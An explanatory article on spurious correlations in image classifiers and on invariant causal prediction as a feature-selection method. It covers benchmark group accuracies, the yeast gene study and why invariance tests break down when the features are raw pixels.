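# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and the limits of invariance-based feature selection

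## What is a spurious correlation in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". A spurious correlation is a relation between a property of the photographs and their labels that holds in the training data but changes or disappears elsewhere. A common example is the grass behind cows. A classifier that relies on the grass can score well on photographs like those it was trained on and then fail on a cow on a beach.

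Some statistical methods remove such cues by comparing data from several places or conditions and keeping only the features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. This makes sense for variables that already have a meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A pixel has no fixed meaning, because the same spot may show a cow's ear in one picture and sky in the next. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the idea to images in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and they call the need for meaningful variables "an awkward assumption" when the inputs are pixels.

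### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A common input size for classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the photograph shows a cow in a field, none of these numbers marks which pixels belong to the cow and which to the field.

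The classifier is a function f from such a list, x, to a label, y. Nowadays f is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the chain turns the pixels into a much shorter list of features, called the representation. The last layer computes a weighted sum of those features for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest sum. Training, rather than a person, determines what each feature responds to.

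Training needs a pile of labelled photographs and a loss ℓ, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong and small when it is right. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over all n training photographs:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The training loss does not depend on why a feature goes with a label. If grass accompanies the label "cow" in nine pictures out of ten, using the grass lowers the average loss, and networks often use it even when the animal's shape alone would be enough to classify the picture.

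### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures come from green pastures and most of the camel pictures from deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it had learned to sort green landscapes from beige ones.

The proposed solution starts with where the pictures came from. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions (a country, a camera, a hospital), with its own distribution. In the thought experiment, 80% of cows stand on pasture in one environment and 90% in another. If 20% and 10% of camels stand on grass in those environments, and both animals are equally common, then cows make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of the pictures with grass in the first environment and 90% in the second. The relation between grass and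 the label "cow" therefore changes between environments, while the relation between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Grass is a spurious feature, a property whose relation to the label varies between environments, and shape is a core feature, a property that belongs to the labelled thing itself.

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 80% right in one country, 90% in the other and 85% on the pooled pictures (if both countries supply equally many). Take it to a coast where only 10% of the cows are on grass and 90% of the camels are, and it gets 10% right. That last figure is its out-of-distribution accuracy: accuracy on test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues set a very demanding version of this as the goal. Write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e. They want the f with the smallest value of

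R^OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over every environment e that could arise,

including ones nobody has photographed. No test set can measure that quantity, so it serves as a target for theory.

Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets so that the two resemble each other. This discards information that would help identify spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, but the popular version mixes the writers evenly. Shuffling the cows and camels the same way leaves only the pooled 85%, from which we can't tell whether a relation varies between countries.

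### Counting by group

Average accuracy hides the problem, so researchers count by group, where a group is one combination of class and spurious feature. Take 2,000 test photographs with these invented results:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Cow on sand | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Camel on grass | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Camel on sand | 900 | 873 | 97% |

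The classifier gets 1,850 of 2,000 images right, or 92.5%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is 40%. If the proportions are swapped, so that 900 cows stand on sand and 900 camels on grass, but the accuracy within each group stays the same, the total falls to 98 + 360 + 495 + 97 = 1,050 correct, or 52.5%. Worst-group accuracy is useful because, with the accuracy within each group fixed, no mixture of these four groups can bring overall accuracy below 40%. It gives no guarantee for images outside the four groups, such as a cow in snow.

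Two test sets dominate this kind of measurement, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set the pattern for both. They built Waterbirds by hand. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

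| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA: woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

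In CelebA's training set, about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with plain ERM and got average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1%. For the Waterbirds average, they weighted the groups by their share of the training data, since the test set is deliberately balanced. The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every group in the training data, so they had fitted the rare cases without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones.

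Both datasets have weaknesses. The Waterbirds images are collages, and the dataset's makers chose how strong the correlation would be. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test set. The 41.1% corresponds to 74 of them, and chance alone could move that figure by about seven points either way.

### The same thing in ordinary data

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for cues that nobody had planted in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that many classifiers have been trained on. They started from a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels, because changing an image to raise one of that network's class scores produces pictures a person can interpret. For each class, they took the features feeding the last layer, multiplied each by its weight for that class, and ran a principal component analysis,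 which finds the directions along which the training photographs of the class differ most. The class score is then a constant plus a sum of contributions, one from each direction. One direction for "hummingbird" tracked bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

For each class, the team then generated synthetic images for the 128 directions along which the class's photographs differed most, starting each image from plain grey and changing it to increase that direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions per class whose synthetic images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A labeller marked a direction as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, if the five training photographs that scored highest on that direction showed the same thing, and if heat maps showed the network responding mostly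 to areas outside the object. The whole job took about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

The study is convincing because Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million other photographs for ones that contained the feature but not the object, and found many that four different networks all assigned to the class anyway. The networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. ImageNet's own test photographs cannot expose this error because the feeders in them appear with hummingbirds.

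They also scored classifiers on 75 feature-only photographs for each of 100 features. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random real photograph of the class gets a higher class score than a random feature-only one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The network used for the search got 0.630, the best network trained on ImageNet alone got 0.882, and the best network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet got 0.921. These scores don't measure how often classifiers fail in everyday use, because the team picked photographs that had already fooled at least two of four networks. The network used for the search was one of the four, which partly explains its low score.

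The best-documented case in medicine concerns collapsed lungs. When air gets between the lung and the chest wall, doctors often put in a tube to drain it, and the tube shows up on the X-ray. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 4,758 chest X-rays. A tube appears in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a collapsed lung and in 266 of the 2,379 without one. A rule based only on the tube would therefore classify 81% of the images correctly.

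Li and colleagues added a single new layer to each of eight large pretrained networks, trained that layer on these X-rays, and looked separately at the smallest collapses, which are the hardest to see. The networks caught between 84% and 97% of these when a tube was in the picture, but only between 44% and 58% when there was none. (The text gives these figures as sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, while a supplementary table labels them AUC. Sensitivity fits better, since every image in the subgroup is a positive case.) Catching half the cases is no better than guessing only if half the healthy patients are also flagged, which is unlikely for networks this accurate overall, so the paper overstates the problem when it describes the lower figures that way. The group without tubes is also small, at 138 images. Still, a patient without a tube may not have been treated yet, and the diagnosis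 matters most for untreated patients.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without. They measured a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and text, with AUCs of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. But their drain labels for healthy lungs came from another network, and three of the five "no drain" images they inspected had a drain, so it's hard to know how much smaller the gap really is.

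Sometimes the cue is the environment itself. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which deals with wildlife cameras in the UK, cites Beery, Van Horn and Perona's finding that classifiers for wildlife camera images do much worse at new locations, largely because a fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly. Medical scanners can also leave traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied machines that image tissue with laser pulses and ultrasound. Even after they corrected the known artefacts, a network could tell perfectly which of two machines of the same model had produced a patient's image. They then trained a classifier for artery disease on data in which the sick patients came disproportionately from one machine. It did well when the test data had the same pattern, but got steadily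 worse as they weakened or reversed it. The performance of a classifier trained on data without the pattern stayed steady across these tests.

### Causes, and a quarrel over the word

The methods for removing such cues use terms from the study of causes. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. The graph represents a set of equations, each of which produces one variable from its parents, usually with some random noise. An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others unchanged.

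In the cow example, the graph might have arrows from country to animal and background, from animal to shape, and from shape and background to the pixels. Grass and "cow" are correlated because they share a parent, the country. Leading a cow onto a beach is an intervention on the background. The country no longer determines the background, but the animal still determines the shape. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains that invariant causal prediction, the method on which much of this work builds, treats every environment as the result of interventions in the graph. The method assumes that none of these interventions changes the equation that produces the label from its parents.

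The chest tube has a different causal graph, because the collapsed lung is the reason for the tube and no third factor causes both. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, due to coincidence or a common cause, as Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. By that definition, the correlation between the tube and the collapsed lung is not spurious. In the model used by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label also produces the unstable features, so they avoid the word "spurious" and call those features "environmental" or "non-invariant".

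Most of the field is less strict. Bell and Wang find that machine learning researchers judge a correlation largely by its practical effects, such as whether it helps or hurts the task. Neuhaus and colleagues call a correlated feature spurious only if a classifier uses it, and harmful only if it can trigger the class on its own, since people use context too. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That definition covers both the grass and the tube, since the tube stops being informative in any clinic that takes the X-ray before treatment. It is also easier to apply than the causal definition, because a researcher with data from two or more environments can test whether a relation changes between them without knowing the direction of causation.

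## How does testing for invariance select features?

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this comparison between environments into a procedure for choosing features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) takes a list of measured features, a target to predict (in classification, the label) and data from two or more environments. It tests every subset of the features for whether the relation between that subset and the target is the same in every environment. It then returns the features that all the passing subsets have in common.

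*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces the idea behind ICP to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who saw in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same when circumstances change. ICP works in reverse, using stable relations to find causes. This inference is harder, because a feature that isn't a cause can also have a stable relation to the target if the environments happen not to disturb it.

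### What has to stay the same

Write Y for the target, X₁ to Xₚ for the features and X_S for the features in a subset S. The invariance assumption is that there is some subset S* for which

P(Yᵉ | X_S*ᵉ = x) is the same in every environment e.

The features themselves can have any distribution in each environment. Peters and colleagues work mostly with a linear version:

Yᵉ = μ + Σ γₖXₖᵉ + εᵉ, summing over the features k in S*.

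The intercept μ and the coefficients γₖ do not depend on the environment. The noise εᵉ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features in S*.

The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as nobody intervenes on Y. Interventions on other variables may give these causes unusual values, but Y still responds to its causes in the same way.

Suppose that rain and fertilizer are the only direct causes of a farm's harvest. A dry region gets less rain, but a field with a given amount of rain and fertilizer yields the same there as anywhere else, so the two together pass the test. Rain alone may fail, because farmers in one region may use more fertilizer, which raises the harvest at every level of rain. If farmers in one region report only half their harvest to the tax office, the reported figure relates to rain and fertilizer differently there than in other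 regions, so even the full set of causes fails.

The researcher doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments, or how, which is a big practical advantage because people rarely know everything that differs between two hospitals or two countries. But the basic version assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both Y and its direct causes. The researcher also must not sort the data into environments by Y or by anything Y influences, because the sorting alone could change the relation between Y and its causes.

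### Testing every subset

For each subset S, including the empty one, the null hypothesis is that the invariance assumption holds for S. In the linear version, this means a regression of Y on the features in S has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. The researcher chooses a significance level α, such as 0.05, which is the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The first takes each environment in turn, fits a regression on the data from all the others, and predicts Y in the environment left out. If the prediction errors are larger than chance would explain, the subset fails. The second test, which is faster but only approximate, fits one regression to all the data and compares the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted Y, across environments. A t-test checks whether the residuals have the same mean in each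 environment as in the others, and an F-test does the same for their variance.

ICP then takes the intersection of the subsets that passed:

Ŝ = ⋂ {S : the test does not reject S}.

ICP guarantees that P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature it returns belongs to S*. This holds because S* satisfies the null hypothesis, so it passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. When S* passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only features in S*. This is true even if many other subsets pass by mistake, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

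The guarantee covers only false discoveries, and ICP may miss some or all of the causes. Peters and colleagues simulated linear systems in 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each, and used several methods to find the direct causes of a chosen variable. ICP kept its rate of false discoveries at or below 5%, while every other method's error rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which relies on the noise not being normally distributed, was best in 54.

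### An example with three environments

The following example is an illustration, with every variable normally distributed around zero. X₁ has variance v and causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + N, where N is noise of variance 1

X₂ = Y + M, where M is noise of variance 1

Like the chest tube on the X-rays, X₂ is a consequence of the label and helps to predict it. In environment A, v is 1, and in environment B it is 4. Environment C is the same as A except that the variance of M is 4. Assuming unlimited data, the table gives the best prediction of Y from each subset, with the variance of the remaining error in brackets.

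| Subset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | 0 (2) |
| {X₁} | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| {X₂} | ⅔X₂ (⅔) | ⅚X₂ (⅚) | ⅓X₂ (4/3) |
| {X₁, X₂} | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (½) | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (½) | 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ (0.8) |

Between A and B, the empty set fails because the error with no features is Y itself, whose variance, v + 1, rises from 2 to 5. {X₂} also fails because its slope changes from 2/3 to 5/6. This slope is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, or (v + 1)/(v + 2). {X₁} passes because Y is always X₁ plus the same noise.

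The subset {X₁, X₂} also passes, although X₂ is not a cause of Y. Once we know X₁, v gives no further information about Y. X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by noise of variance 1, so the best prediction of Y in both environments is their average. The subsets that pass are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection is {X₁}.

Environment C changes how X₂ depends on Y. X₂ is a noisier indicator there, so the best prediction becomes 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂. {X₁, X₂} therefore fails the invariance test once C is included, and {X₁} is the only subset that passes.

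ICP gives the same answer with two environments as with three, but the intersection matters more with two. With only A and B, a researcher who chose the passing subset with the smallest error would choose {X₁, X₂}, which has an error variance of ½ instead of the 1 from X₁ alone. In C, the rule ½X₁ + ½X₂ has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than X₁ alone. If the variance of M rose to 16, the rule's error variance would be 4.25.

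Two environments can be enough to reject every wrong subset if several things change between them. *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) gives an example much like this one, with one cause and one effect of Y. The second environment doubles the scale of the noise in both the cause and the effect, and only the true cause passes the invariance test.

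### When ICP returns nothing

Now suppose the researcher has only A and C. The distribution of X₁ is the same in both, so Y has variance 2 in both, and the empty set passes. Its intersection with any other set is empty, so ICP returns no features, even though X₁ causes Y. The same happens when there is only one environment, or when someone splits one uniform dataset at random. In each case, nothing has disturbed the causes of Y enough to show that Y depends on them.

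More varied environments help ICP find direct causes. With unlimited data and no interventions on Y, adding an environment never shrinks the set of features that ICP returns, and may enlarge it. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes if each feature has an environment in which someone intervened on it alone and changed its mean or variance. Far fewer interventions are often enough.

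ICP can also return the empty set because no subset passes. Suppose someone intervenes on Y instead of X₁ or X₂, by raising the variance of N in environment A from 1 to 2. The error variance rises from 2 to 3 for the empty set and from 1 to 2 for {X₁}. The slope for {X₂} rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and the best prediction from both features becomes ⅓X₁ + ⅔X₂. Every subset therefore fails, and ICP returns the empty set by definition.

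An empty result can mean that the environments are too similar or that they differ in a way the method does not allow. A researcher can tell which by checking whether any subset of features passed the invariance test. If some did, the environments are too similar, and more varied data may solve the problem. If none did, the list of features may lack an important cause, Y may not depend linearly on the features, or the environment may affect Y directly.

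This kind of failure is fairly safe because it produces no false claim. Hidden variables can cause a worse failure, in which the true direct causes fail the test and some other subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that even then, with unlimited data, ICP returns only direct or indirect causes of Y, never its effects. The result assumes that no two influences in the system cancel each other exactly.

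### Genes in yeast

The best test of ICP on real data uses baker's yeast, because biologists can check ICP's causal claims by experiment. The data cover the activity of 6,170 genes, measured by the amount of messenger RNA each one produces. They include 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and pooled the deletion strains into another. They took each gene in turn as the target Y and looked for its causes among the other genes.

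They divided the deletion strains into three groups. To test whether a gene affected a target, they used only the two groups that did not contain that gene's deletion, so the search never used the result it was trying to predict. They also left out any strain in which the target itself was deleted, since that would be an intervention on Y. To keep the number of tests manageable, they first used a standard prediction method to pick ten candidate causes for each target and then tested subsets of at most three.

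A prediction that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if deleting A pushed B's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of random guesses would meet this standard. ICP made eight predictions that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. Eight independent random guesses would get at least six right about once in 70,000 attempts. Several other methods, including ones based on correlation and on estimating a whole causal graph, each got at most two of their eight strongest predictions right.

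The result is impressive, but eight predictions are very few for more than 6,000 genes, and the success rate depends on how strictly the researchers filtered targets. They had discarded any target for which even the best subset fitted poorly, with a p-value of 0.1 or less. When they lowered that threshold to 0.01, ICP made 21 predictions and only nine were correct. The experiment also can't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, because deleting a gene may affect the target through other genes.

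Meinshausen and colleagues later proposed a stricter standard, which requires a deletion to push both genes outside the range of all the other data. Bühlmann reports the results for a version of ICP that also ranks its predictions by how consistently they appear across repeated runs. The top five predictions were all correct, as were seven of the top nine.

The study depends on every variable being the activity of a named gene. In one example from the original paper, the target is the gene YMR321C. Its activity varies much more among the deletion strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set fails. Once the test accounts for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, and the subset {YPL273W} passes. This comparison makes sense because the column labelled YPL273W measures the same gene in all 1,639 samples. A biologist can also use the name to identify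 which gene to delete to check the claim.

ICP can also handle yes-or-no labels if the linear regression is replaced with a logistic one, which predicts probabilities. Peters and colleagues applied this version to 4,739 American pupils, with 13 recorded features such as test scores and family income, and asked what causes a pupil to get a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments, those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived farther away, on the assumption that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Two features had an effect in all of them: the pupil's score on an achievement test, and whether the father lacked a college degree. Nobody can run an experiment to check this answer, so it is much weaker evidence for the method than the yeast study.

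### Relations that are not straight lines

The linear tests can go wrong when the true relation is curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which linear ICP returns an effect of Y. The average of X₁ differs between environments, and

Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + N

X₂ = ½X₁² − X₁ + Y + M

where N and M are independent normal noise with the same variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + N + M, and so Y = X₁ + ½X₂ + ½(N − M). That is a linear equation for Y with the same coefficients everywhere, and its noise is independent of both features. {X₁, X₂} therefore passes. X₁ alone fails because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover. No other subset passes either, so ICP returns X₂ along with X₁, and the guarantee no longer holds. The functions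 have to match very precisely for this to happen, and Bühlmann notes that a linear test on strongly curved data more typically rejects every subset.

To avoid the problem, Heinze-Deml and colleagues test the more general hypothesis that Y is independent of the environment E given X_S. This means that once we know the features in S, knowing which environment a sample came from gives us no more information about Y. They compare six tests of this hypothesis. One checks whether adding the environment as an input improves predictions of Y. Another, which did consistently well in their simulations, fits a single flexible curve to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.

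Every invariance test can miss some kinds of change, because no useful test of conditional independence can control its error rate without assumptions about the data. For example, suppose Y rises by 2 for each unit of X in one environment and falls by 1 in another, with equal amounts of data, the same noise in both, and X spread symmetrically around zero. The pooled line has a slope of ½, which leaves residuals of 1.5X plus noise in the first environment and −1.5X plus noise in the second. These have the same distribution, so the residual test cannot detect that the two relations have opposite signs. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with X within each environment would reveal the difference.

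More flexible tests have less power, meaning they are less able to reject wrong subsets. In simulations with six variables, all the tests kept false discoveries near or below the intended 5%. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of features it shared with the true set by the number of features in either set. The average score was about 0.4, mostly because of targets with no causes, for which the empty set is the right answer. The score was at best about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three. For one target, the results got worse when the sample size rose from 2,000 to 5,000. The flexible curves never fit perfectly, and with more data these small errors more often led the tests to detect false differences between environments.

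Features that carry nearly the same information cause another difficulty. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for the causes of countries' fertility rates among nine measures, with continents as environments. Of the three subsets that passed, one contained only the death rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant death rate along with various economic measures. The three subsets have no feature in common, so their intersection is empty, but each contains one of the two death rates. The researchers call such a pair a defining set. If the assumptions hold, at least one of its members is very likely a cause, though the data can't show which.

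They also used the passing subsets to predict how fertility in each country changed between 1973 and 2008, without using any data from that country's continent. The prediction intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, and they did so 88% of the time. Intervals from a random forest (a standard prediction method) that used all nine measures contained it 61% of the time.

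### Stability as a score

ICP's strict pass-or-fail tests and its search through every subset have led other researchers to look for softer versions. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and call the list of weights a mask. They multiply the features by the mask, train a small separate predictor in each environment, and measure its loss there. A mask s gets the score

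U(s) = average loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments,

where lower is better and λ sets how much stability counts. The default is 0.1.

The search for good masks uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. Here the training data are 500 masks produced by simpler selection methods and by random choice. ICP's minor role is to make features that look more invariant appear in more of these masks. The search starts from ten random masks and adjusts each one over 100 steps, with some randomness, towards masks that have a low score and are likely under the diffusion model. The method then keeps the features that most often rank near the top.

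Malarkkan and colleagues tested this on 12 tabular datasets, such as credit records and house prices, and got better average results than ICP and six other methods on all of them. For the six classification tasks they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. It rose from 0.835 with ICP to 0.984 on a dataset of human activities and from 0.848 to 0.985 on radar data. On the other four, the gains were between 0.013 and 0.032. Some of these small gains are hard to trust because the full method's score on one credit dataset is 0.762 in one of the paper's tables and 0.725 in another, and the second figure is below ICP's 0.748.

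Removing ICP from the method made the results vary more between environments on all four datasets where the researchers tried it. The effect on average accuracy was mixed, and on one dataset the prediction error fell from 22.9 to 20.3. ICP therefore seems to contribute mostly to stability.

However, a stable loss is not the same as an invariant relation. In the three-environment example above, with squared error as the loss, {X₁} scores 1.00, {X₂} about 0.95 and {X₁, X₂} about 0.60, where lower is better. The score therefore favours {X₁, X₂}, which ICP rejects, and ranks X₂, the effect of Y, above X₁, its cause. λ would have to exceed 20 for {X₁} to beat {X₁, X₂}, but the largest value the researchers tried was 0.5.

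The separate predictors can also hide a reversed correlation. Suppose 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass in one country, and the proportions are reversed in another. A predictor trained separately in each country could use the background to get 80% right, so the loss would be the same in both, even though grass indicates a cow in one and a camel in the other. Given enough data, ICP would reject the background.

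Malarkkan and colleagues also created the environments themselves, by splitting each dataset or transforming groups of features, so their results do not show how well the method handles differences between real places. Their largest dataset had 561 features, and they list scaling to far more features as an unsolved problem.

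## Why does the test break down when the features are pixels?

ICP worked on the yeast data because each column of the table held the activity of one gene in every sample. A researcher can also run ICP on a table of photographs, with one column for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, but a pixel column does not measure the same thing in every photograph. ICP will therefore usually return no features, even with more photographs or faster computers.

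### What a candidate feature has to be

The test compares the relation between a feature and the label across environments, so the feature has to be the same quantity in every sample. If a column held blood pressure at one hospital and body weight at another, its relation to the label would differ between the hospitals, but we could not infer anything about causes from that difference.

It must also be possible for a cause to change each candidate at least partly separately from the others. ICP uses environments that change some features and leave others alone. If two features always change together, no environment can show which of them matters.

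Finally, some subset of the candidates must in fact be invariant, as Peters and colleagues assume. Otherwise there is nothing for ICP to find.

Recorded variables often meet these conditions because someone has already decided what is worth measuring. Even examples about images tend to start from such variables. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cow-or-camel classifier with three candidate features: the animal's body shape, the background colour, and the temperature or time when the photograph was taken. Invariance then picks out the shape, but only after someone has done the hard part of extracting "body shape" from the pixels.

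*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) distinguishes feature selection, which chooses from a list of plausible variables, from feature learning, which has to construct the variables first. The paper treats functions of the pixels as meaningful, but not the pixels themselves.

### The same pixel shows different things

A pixel near the centre of the image may show a bird's wing in one photograph and water in the next. The pixel can fail the test for this reason alone, even when the bird's appearance has a stable relation to the label.

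Suppose all waterbirds are white, all landbirds are dark, and the two are equally common. The background at a given pixel is equally likely to be white or dark, regardless of which kind of bird is in the photograph. In one environment, the photographers stood close, so the pixel falls on the bird in 60% of the photographs. In the other, they stood farther away, so it falls on the bird in only 20%.

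In the first environment, the pixel is white in 80% of the waterbird photographs (the 60% where it shows the bird, plus half of the remaining 40%) and in 20% of the landbird photographs, so a white pixel indicates a waterbird 80% of the time. In the second environment, the pixel is white in 60% of the waterbird photographs and 40% of the landbird photographs, so a white pixel indicates a waterbird 60% of the time. The pixel fails the test even though the birds and backgrounds are the same in both environments, and more photographs would only make the failure more certain.

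Chalupka and colleagues give another example of this difficulty, using images with black bars at random positions. A horizontal bar, which is a complete row of black pixels, makes a certain behaviour more likely in whoever sees the image. The relevant variable is whether the image contains a horizontal bar in any row. On a 10 by 10 grid where the other pixels are black half the time, adding one bar in a random row raises the chance that any given pixel is black from 50% to 55%. No single pixel represents the bar, but a rule that checks each row for an unbroken black line would detect it with few mistakes.

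### Causes act on the scene

Arjovsky and colleagues ask what the causal graph of "hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels" would be. They think it reasonable to assume that causal relations hold between the real things in front of the camera, not between pixels. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, agree that the assumptions behind invariant subsets are unlikely to hold for pixels. They add that the assumptions might hold for latent variables, which are quantities that helped produce the image but aren't directly observed, such as an object's shape or position.

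Chalupka and colleagues argue this point at length, which neither paper does. They say that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. If one thing causes another, it must be possible, to some extent, to change one without changing the other, but nobody can remove a horizontal bar from an image without changing any pixels.

The differences between environments are also differences in the scene. Kamath and colleagues imagine one set of cow photographs from Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, and another from India, where many more stand on city streets. Moving a cow from a field to a street changes tens of thousands of pixel values, in a pattern that depends on the photograph.

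ICP finds every direct cause if, for example, there is a separate intervention on each feature. For pixels, that would require at least 150,528 environments, each altering one number in the image. Peters and colleagues also give a version in which a single environment disturbs all the features together, but the disturbances must be random and independent of one another, and pixels that show the same street do not change independently.

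Anyone with an image editor can change a single pixel, and the theory of Chalupka and colleagues relies on edits that change the image and leave the world alone. The test still breaks down, because images from two countries don't differ by single-pixel edits, and changing one pixel almost never changes what a person would call the animal.

This bears on what ICP ought to return. Even with hidden variables, ICP is meant to return only direct or indirect causes of the label. If the animal is what produces both the label and the pixels, no pixel is a cause of the label, and the empty set is the correct answer. It is no help to someone who wants a classifier. (If people assign the labels by looking at the photographs, the pixels do influence the label, and the argument has to change.)

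### Core and spurious content in one number

ICP can keep or drop a pixel, but it can't separate the things that affect that pixel's value. Each pixel in a chest X-ray records how much radiation got through everything along one line, so a rib, the lung and a drainage tube can all affect the same number, and ICP can't remove only the tube's effect. In a photograph of a cow on sand, evening light changes the colour of both the cow and the sand.

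The following example is an illustration with two pixels. A core feature c causes the label y, and y influences a spurious feature s with a strength a that depends on the environment:

y = c + N

s = a·y + M

p₁ = c + s

p₂ = c − s

Here c, N and M are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher has data from two environments, one with a = 1 and one with a = 3, and sees only y and the two pixels. The table gives the best prediction of y from each subset, with the variance of the remaining error in brackets. The last row uses a new variable made from both pixels instead of a subset.

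| Features | a = 1 | a = 3 | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | Yes |
| p₁ | 0.50p₁ (0.50) | 0.27p₁ (0.12) | No |
| p₂ | −0.50p₂ (1.50) | −0.36p₂ (0.21) | No |
| p₁ and p₂ | 0.5p₁ + 0p₂ (0.50) | 0.2p₁ − 0.1p₂ (0.10) | No |
| Average, (p₁ + p₂)/2 | c (1) | c (1) | Yes |

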